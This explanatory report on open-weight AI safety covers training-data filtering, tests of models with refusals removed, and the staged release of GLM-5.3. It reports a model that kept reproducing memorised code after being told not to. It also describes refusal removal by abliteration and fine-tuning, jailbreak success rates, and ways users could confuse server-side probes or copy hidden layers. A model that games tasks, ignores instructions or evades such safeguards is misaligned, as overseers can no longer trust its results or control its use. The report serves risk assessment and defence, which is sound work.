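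Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a larger effect in bigger models, and barely affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

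One virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the loss in the largest model. An average across all viruses can therefore hide how little effect filtering has for some of them. In their survey, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. A model trained on the rest of the field may need only a little extra data to learn the missing part.

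The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Those in *Deep Ignorance* have about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3, and those in the 2026 experiments are smaller still. Filtering has had stronger effects in bigger models, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt.

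### Open-weight developers that filter

Several developers have filtered the training data for models they released, with mixed results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the filtering of OpenAI's gpt-oss. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) gives Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maiwald and colleagues discuss two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

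| Model | What the developer left out | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Hazardous biosecurity text, and about half the data in several biology datasets | Halving the biology data had no substantial effect |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking data, in both text and practice tasks | Score on Moonshot's hacking test of 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts |
| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Unknown, for lack of an unfiltered version to compare |
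| ESM3-open | Many viral proteins | Much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for others |

The gpt-oss result is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved as it had for gpt-oss. After further training to remove refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. But a model trained on half of a large collection can still learn most of what it would from the whole. The comparison is also a poor test of the filter for hazardous text, which OpenAI had reused from GPT-4o.

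*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral sequences would give it the abilities that its developers had tried to leave out. Casper and colleagues cite work on niche topics like this one as evidence that filtering them out gives no durable protection. Maiwald and colleagues mention another experiment, in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes missing from its training data improved some abilities that could be misused.

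Other companies reveal less. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering, but the public doesn't know exactly how they do it or how well it works. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies keep their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Unless a company details what it removed, outsiders can't tell whether a poor result comes from a weak filter or a limit of filtering itself.

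### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering works best for specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, and much less well for habits such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to be abusive, so removing a small set of documents wouldn't prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Earlier work had found that they were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise and reject it.

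Hacking is hard to filter out for a different reason. It overlaps with ordinary programming and security work, so a model that can find a bug to fix it has much of what it needs to exploit one. Moonshot tried to remove hacking data while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved about four in five tasks and outperformed its predecessor. AISI found that it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which also suggests that a great deal of hacking ability remains. O'Brien calls Moonshot's results "pretty weak" and worries that headlines about the cuts give the opposite impression.

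Filtering text cannot prevent a model from learning through practice. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model can discover methods that weren't in its pretraining data. Moonshot removed hacking data from this stage as well. But someone with the weights can train the model on new tasks, and Wallace and colleagues point out that training for harmless science or security work could build dangerous skills as a by-product.

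A model might also work out missing knowledge from harmless facts. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models combined information scattered across their training data to reach conclusions no single document stated. One reader of O'Brien's posts suggested that a model with no knowledge of bombs might still design one from general physics and chemistry if someone described what the device should do without calling it a bomb. Preventing this could mean removing the science or reasoning ability that makes the model useful. *Deep Ignorance* tested recall of specialised facts, so it offers little evidence about this risk. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models become more capable.

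### Combining filtering with other defences

Circuit breakers help with the main weakness O'Brien and colleagues found. Filtered models with circuit breakers mostly failed to answer biology questions even when the prompt included the relevant text. They also resisted attacks on their activations better than models with either defence alone. But when the attacker fine-tuned a model first and then supplied the text, every combination of defences failed. Adding circuit breakers is therefore most useful when a careful deployer runs the model for people who can't change its weights.

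Refusal training can still work on a model that doesn't know the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. This model may simply have learned to refuse text that looked unfamiliar. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

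Teaching the model false information about the dangerous subject was less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite biology papers to include errors and added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This often raised the models' scores on the biosecurity questions, possibly because even false biology made them better at guessing the answers.

A newer approach uses some of the removed text to push the model away from the subject. *DETER* (2026) filters medical text out of ordinary pretraining and, during the same run, uses part of it to adjust the model in the opposite direction from normal learning. It was harder to teach the model medicine later when this was done with whole documents than with individual tokens. The largest model in the study had about 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on a model the size of Kimi.

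### The cost to biology and to developers

A filter that removes dangerous biology may also remove material that doctors and vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, then tested the model's knowledge of ordinary biology with high-school and college exam questions. Those questions would reveal little about whether the model had lost knowledge that a working virologist needs. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly strict filter mainly hurt scores in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter was meant to remove only medicine, but it also slightly reduced knowledge of biology.

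When a filtered model's weights are public, a legitimate laboratory can train the missing knowledge back in. Doing this to a protein model costs $80, a small expense for a vaccine researcher, but an attacker with the right data can do it for the same price. A developer that hosts its models can instead offer one to the public and a more knowledgeable one to vetted scientists, though if it relies on filtering, it would normally have to train both.

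Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper way to produce both versions. The method, called GRAM, adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, only the virology neurons change, so the developer can later delete them along with most of what the model learned about the subject. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the neurons worked about as well as filtering, including in resisting fine-tuning. A developer could publish weights without the virology neurons and keep the full model on its own servers for approved laboratories. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models, and notes that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

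Filtering adds little to the cost of training a model, but only organisations that can afford pretraining can use it. A hospital or small company that adapts someone else's model has to accept the developer's choice of data. Biderman told Fortune that the expense of pretraining also keeps most academic and non-profit groups from doing this research. Casper and colleagues warn that a faulty filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, which can make mistakes expensive even for a developer. Even if a developer filters its data correctly, a misuser can choose another company's unfiltered model.

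## Testing a model as others could alter it

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge what people could do with the model after changing it. Most published safety tests cover only the unchanged model, often by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. A good result is useful to a hospital that will run the model as it is, but someone with a private copy can remove the refusals, train the model further or give it new tools.

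### Why a test of the released model gives a lower bound

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests in a test. Anyone who downloads it can get at least those 20 answers by sending the same requests. After abliterating the model they might get 95, and after training it on the subject they might get better answers than the original could have written. The test result is a lower bound on what someone misusing the model can get from it.

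Testing a model with only its refusals removed gives a higher estimate of what it can do than testing the unaltered model. The result is still a lower bound, because further training and better tools can add new abilities.

### The safety gap

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has built software that measures how much a model's refusals hide. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities by multiplying two numbers:

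effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model gets right. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between the result with the safeguards removed and the result with them in place.

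For example, a model that gets 80% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and leaves its knowledge unchanged, the score becomes 0.76 and the safety gap is 0.72.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested chat models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by abliteration and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. They measured compliance with 1,111 requests that another language model had written about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks.

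On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. The safety gap widened with model size because removing refusals exposed more knowledge in the larger models. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

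With refusals in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a test of the released versions would not have shown this growth. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, complying much more often than the others even before anyone altered it.

The scores are rough. The smallest model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge, since always picking the longest option scores 46%. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, so it overestimates the danger if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, although abliteration did not.

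The toolkit can also underestimate the danger, because it does not teach the model about weapons or hacking, which an attacker with money and expertise might do.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much an attacker could achieve by altering the model. Wallace and colleagues used the company's own reinforcement-learning methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

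OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to browse the web while answering questions. The training data included public biology tests, questions that OpenAI had developed with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory protocols with errors that o3, a hosted OpenAI model, had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

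For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a browser and a terminal with standard hacking tools. To prevent cheating, they blocked websites that contained solutions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model with High capability in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

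The training made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

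Altering the model barely improved its hacking ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether hints helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

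OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

### Objections to the study

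OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The result depended on what competitors had released. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the altered gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI judged them strong enough that gpt-oss would add little risk.

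If every developer reasons this way, a series of small steps could make very dangerous models public without any single release seeming to matter. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, so correcting the underestimate would strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

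The study's attacker had a larger budget than most misusers would. OpenAI says the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, that would cost $4.2 million, so an attacker with several million dollars could afford a similar amount of computing. A government could spend more, but the study was probably limited more by its data and tools than by its budget.

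The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also worked alone, although earlier research had found that several agents dividing up a task can do better. Wallace and colleagues also did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they say that doing so might have improved it further.

An attacker can also make many more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts at each professional challenge would be enough to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failures against a live network might alert its defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Even a test of an altered model cannot rule out that someone else will get more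 from it.

OpenAI was also judging its own product. It asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods, and gave them an early draft, unpublished details and an hour of questions and answers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. For instance, it added training data on faulty protocols and a new test based on protocols not available online. It declined to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, because it expected little further gain.

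Few developers had published even this much. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed earlier disclosures and found that Meta said it had tested Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba had published refusal tests for Qwen 2.5, apparently without trying to remove the model's safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests.

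### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Government institutes have tested some of the strongest open-weight models, but mostly without altering them. In July 2026, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

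CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench. Each required it to build the most powerful exploit it could for a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of them. The tasks require offensive skill, but a security researcher might do the same work, and nothing in them identifies a victim or a crime.

This difference probably explains why another tester's result seemed to conflict. According to The Next Web, SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both helpful and harmful uses). The two results agree if SaferAI's hacking tasks resembled CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

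CAISI's and SaferAI's biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. SaferAI's tasks may have looked more like ordinary research, but CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

Abliteration would make little difference to the exploit-building result, because the model already attempts every task, but further training or better tools might raise its score. Abliteration could greatly change the result for openly malicious requests, though someone misusing the model might not need it if they left out the malicious purpose.

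The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before its weights were public. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

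The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than many real ones, since it had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way through.

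Kimi K3 attempted all of this work despite its safeguards. The institutes reported no results for a version with its refusals removed or with extra training in hacking, so these scores are also a lower bound.

### What an adequate test would include

The four tests differ in how far they go towards imitating an attacker.

| Test | Refusals removed | Extra training in the dangerous subject | Tools |
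|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | Browser and terminal |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | No | No | Yes, for hacking |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | None reported | None reported | Yes, for hacking |

An adequate test would begin with alterations that require few resources, because the most people can make them. Casper and colleagues list many besides fine-tuning, including merging, quantization, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and changes to a model's activations. They say no existing set of tests covers them all. One failed attack is weak evidence of safety because small changes in its settings can make it succeed, so TamperBench tries 40 settings for each attack. Testing every combination would take too many resources, and researchers don't yet know which ones a developer can safely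 skip.

The developer would then train copies of the model on each dangerous subject, with specialists choosing the data, and report how much data and computing power it used. If it had filtered the original training data, it would train one copy on the material it had removed. It would also give the model relevant documents and good agent software, since a model that lacks knowledge may still be able to use what it finds.

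The developer would need to compare the altered model with rival open-weight models altered in the same way. It would also need to check the model against a limit on absolute risk set before seeing the results, because otherwise it could keep raising the limit as competitors release stronger models. Written tests cannot settle whether a novice would get further with the model than with a search engine. A direct answer would require a trial in which people attempt harmless versions of the work, some with the model's help and some without.

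For careless users, the developer would also test the common quantized formats and copies fine-tuned on ordinary data, and publish the results.

Outside testers also need access early enough to influence the release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out, when it could still warn users but could not prevent the weights from being copied. Z.ai later allowed two weeks for testing before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to abliterate a model, but it may be too short to collect specialist data, train several altered versions and fix the problems found.

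### What a test cannot foresee

A published weights file doesn't change, but people may find ways to make the model more capable. Computing gets cheaper, agent software improves, and newer models can generate training data for older ones. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning made models significantly more capable than advertised. Years from now, an attacker could combine an old model with methods that its developer could not have tested.

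A developer can retest its old models as new methods appear. But if an open-weight model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can only warn people, not recall the copies.

A model can also become less important as it ages. In August 2025, no model that OpenAI tested could complete its simulated network attacks unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a different simulated network. An attacker today would probably choose a newer model over spending a million dollars to improve gpt-oss. Defenders can also use that time to repair software and strengthen other protections.

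A developer could allow for future improvements by releasing a model only if its altered versions fall well below the danger threshold. Casper and colleagues say researchers still have a poor understanding of how much simple changes can raise an open-weight model's abilities, so there is little evidence on how large that safety margin should be.

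## Delaying and staging a release, with GLM-5.3 as the example

In a staged release, a developer opens a model to more people step by step, usually starting with vetted testers or a hosted service and publishing the weights last. Until the weights are public, the developer can still change the model, filter requests and revoke access. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026, holding back the weights for two weeks because the model was better at hacking than the company had expected.

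### What each stage allows

Casper and colleagues see staging as a way for a developer to watch for unexpected uses while it can still revise its safeguards or plans. What the developer can learn depends on who has access to the model and how they access it.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | What specialists can get the model to do | Retrain the model, or warn the makers of vulnerable software |
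| Public hosted service | How ordinary customers use and misuse the model | Adjust filters, ban accounts, restore an earlier version |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers train the model to do, and how well its refusals hold up | Retrain the model, or postpone the weights |
| Public weights | Only what users and outside testers report | Publish a new version |

Some of this work still helps after the release. If the developer retrains the model beforehand, every copy includes the change. If partners use the model to find a flaw in a browser and the flaw is fixed, the fix remains. Filters, bans and rollbacks don't affect private copies.

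Casper and colleagues expect a developer at the fine-tuning stage to leave customers' training data unrestricted, because customers have little reason to disguise what they are doing when there is no filter to evade. But someone who plans to misuse the model and knows when the weights will be released can wait and experiment in private, so a trial period with no visible misuse is weak evidence that nobody intends harm.

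### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights.

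Z.ai had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German account of the release, gives Z.ai's own scores. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, the new model scored 84.5% and the old one 77.2%. On ExploitBench, the exploit-building test, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws but hadn't intended such a large improvement in exploiting them. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with Z.ai's training methods and enough computing power could have made the same improvement, even though tests of GLM-5.2 as released had not indicated it was possible.

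Z.ai first opened GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities among the testers, along with Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. According to Z.ai figures reported in SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the tests found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

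Ordinary customers could also use the model before the weights came out, through Z.ai's API or a subscription costing $18 to $168 a month. The company said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai meant these to block attacks while allowing people to fix bugs, teach security or test systems with permission.

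GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Z.ai said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which still lets people copy, change, fine-tune and sell the model. But companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, counting affiliates, must pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out under the MIT licence the day before GLM-5.3.

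### What people received with the download

Only one of Z.ai's three protections, refusal training, came with the weights. The other two, screening and monitoring requests and restricting some functions to verified users, stayed on Z.ai's servers. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, gives two commands that install standard software and start a server, and neither adds a filter. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged when it announced the model that it could not control how people changed or used it after release.

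The refusals didn't last long either, since the start-up Abliteration was selling access to a version without them within days.

GLM-5.3's size kept some people from running it at home. It has about 753 billion parameters, and the full file takes up 1,508 gigabytes. The most heavily compressed version available at release still needed 217 gigabytes and would have lost considerable quality. KIberblick calculated that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could barely load a 467-gigabyte version. Such a computer is too expensive for most hobbyists but cheap for a criminal group, and anyone can rent larger machines or pay a host to run the model.

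The revenue clause gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts. For example, Z.ai could require a big cloud company to filter requests as a condition of passing the review. The clause doesn't apply to small hosts, which are more likely to offer the model without safeguards.

### How well the released model could hack

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

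Japan's AI Safety Institute published a more detailed test on 30 October, described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute tested the model on all 41 of ExploitBench's known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. The model had one attempt at each flaw, with up to 300 exchanges with the test software. The test software ran the model's code and awarded up to 16 points for what it could do, with full marks if it let an attacker run any code they chose.

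On the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that affected how the model used its reasoning, including whether it could see its earlier reasoning, and retested both models.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the most advanced level |
|---|---|---|
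| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

The institute didn't determine which of the three settings mattered most. Its second result is close to Z.ai's own, which works out to 8.70 points. CAISI's figure was higher, about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task. Running all 41 tasks cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

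These scores don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary browser, because the test ran V8 on its own, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen analyses or even exploits for them in training. But the first run shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model. An attacker with a private copy can keep changing the settings until the model performs well.

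The speed of release was also a problem for the testers. On 2 October, five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public, the same institute had reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, a finding based on tests of GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's analysis of 29 September compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, GLM-5.3 remained well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own table.

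Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks by running the officially released weights through 13 scenarios based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

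Irregular also found a reason to doubt some bug-finding scores. When it planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 often reproduced the original code from memory, which can reveal what has changed. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model kept using memorised code after being explicitly told not to. Irregular had seen hosted models do this too, so the problem affects more than Z.ai's results. The flaws that Z.ai's partners found in real software are better evidence of skill if nobody had reported them before.

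### How well its refusals held

In Anthropic's analysis, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Part of that difference probably comes from the classifiers on Anthropic's servers, which a private copy of GLM-5.3 lacks.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and charges for restricted access to models with similar abilities, so it benefits if customers and governments consider GLM-5.3 unsafe. Irregular's results support the finding on safeguards, since the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks even with its weights unaltered. Those tasks were simulations, and the model might refuse more often if a request openly described a crime, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

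### Whether anyone has used it in an attack

According to Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than five weeks after its release. No such attack appears in coverage of the tests in late October and November, and none seems to have come to light by early December.

This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the model had made large attacks easy for beginners, investigators would probably have traced at least one to it by now. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has misused the model. A private copy sends no records to Z.ai, and the code and network traffic that the victim of a break-in usually sees need not reveal which model helped. Japan's institute mentions reports of attackers installing an open-weight model on cloud machines they had taken over, though 日本時事新聞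 does not name the model.

### What the delay achieved

For two weeks, Z.ai's partners could use the model to search for software flaws while attackers could not yet run it in private. Each flaw fixed in that time was one fewer for attackers to find later. But Z.ai's total of 2,436 is the number of flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers confirm it, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Two weeks is very little time to do that for hundreds of projects.

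The gap between hosted and open-weight models had already given defenders much more time than the two-week delay did. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since the spring and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CAISI estimated the gap at four months, the lower end of the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models. The delay was useful mainly because defenders knew which model was coming and when, and could prepare for it.

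It is harder to tell whether the delay made the model itself safer. KIberblick concluded that outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai accomplished in the two weeks. The company could have let them judge by publishing refusal rates from before and after, along with a list of the changes it made in response to its partners' tests. Even if it did strengthen the refusals, Anthropic still got past them with simple methods a month later.

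Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before it had finished its assessments, which suggests it had already largely decided to publish. A delay can prevent harm only if a bad enough result would lead the developer to postpone the release further or cancel it. Since 28 August, other companies have held most of the remaining control. Hugging Face, for example, took down one altered version of GLM-5.3 and left others online.

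### Keeping part of the model back

A developer that wants to keep control for longer than two weeks could limit how much of a model people can run themselves. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this, each as a possible step before a full release. None counts as an open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently.

The most practical option is split deployment, in which the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. To generate each token, the user's machine might run the first layers and send the resulting activations to the server, which runs the middle layers and sends back its own activations. The user's machine then runs the last layers and picks the token. The developer can cut off a user at any time, and could run a probe on the activations to look for harmful requests, as Anthropic does with Claude.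 But users can alter the layers they hold, which might remove some of the refusals or confuse the probe.

Sending activations back and forth also slows the model down. Z.ai's service generates about 90 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes 11 seconds. If each token also required a 50-millisecond round trip to a server, the answer would take about a minute.

The greater risk is that someone copies the hidden layers. The user sees their inputs and outputs, and can train replacement layers to match. Casper and colleagues say attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the model grows or as the developer hides more of it. Hiding more layers also leaves the user with less to study or adapt, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing the model.

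Hardware locking ties a model to particular machines. Secure chips check that the developer has approved the model for that machine before they run it, so a copied file would be useless elsewhere. Makers of conventional software already use locks of this kind. Locking an AI model would require specialised hardware that many users don't have and smaller developers may not be able to afford. A lock also wouldn't stop an approved user from jailbreaking the model, and if one person extracted the weights, everyone else could run them on ordinary machines. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful in niche applications at best.

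The third approach uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For instance, it can add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 and get an encrypted 7. A developer could publish an encrypted model that accepts only prompts the developer has encrypted. Users would run the model on their own machines but would first have to send each prompt to the developer, who could refuse to encrypt a harmful one. Users would therefore lose the privacy that leads many organisations to choose open weights. The method is also far from practical for large models. Existing systems can handle tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

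## Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can publish a model's weights under a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use the model on condition that they avoid listed uses. Companies that want to stay within the law have reason to comply. The licence does much less to stop someone who breaks it in private, because the developer can't block harmful requests to private copies. To enforce the licence, the developer would have to discover the breach, find the person responsible and win in court.

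### From terms of service to licences

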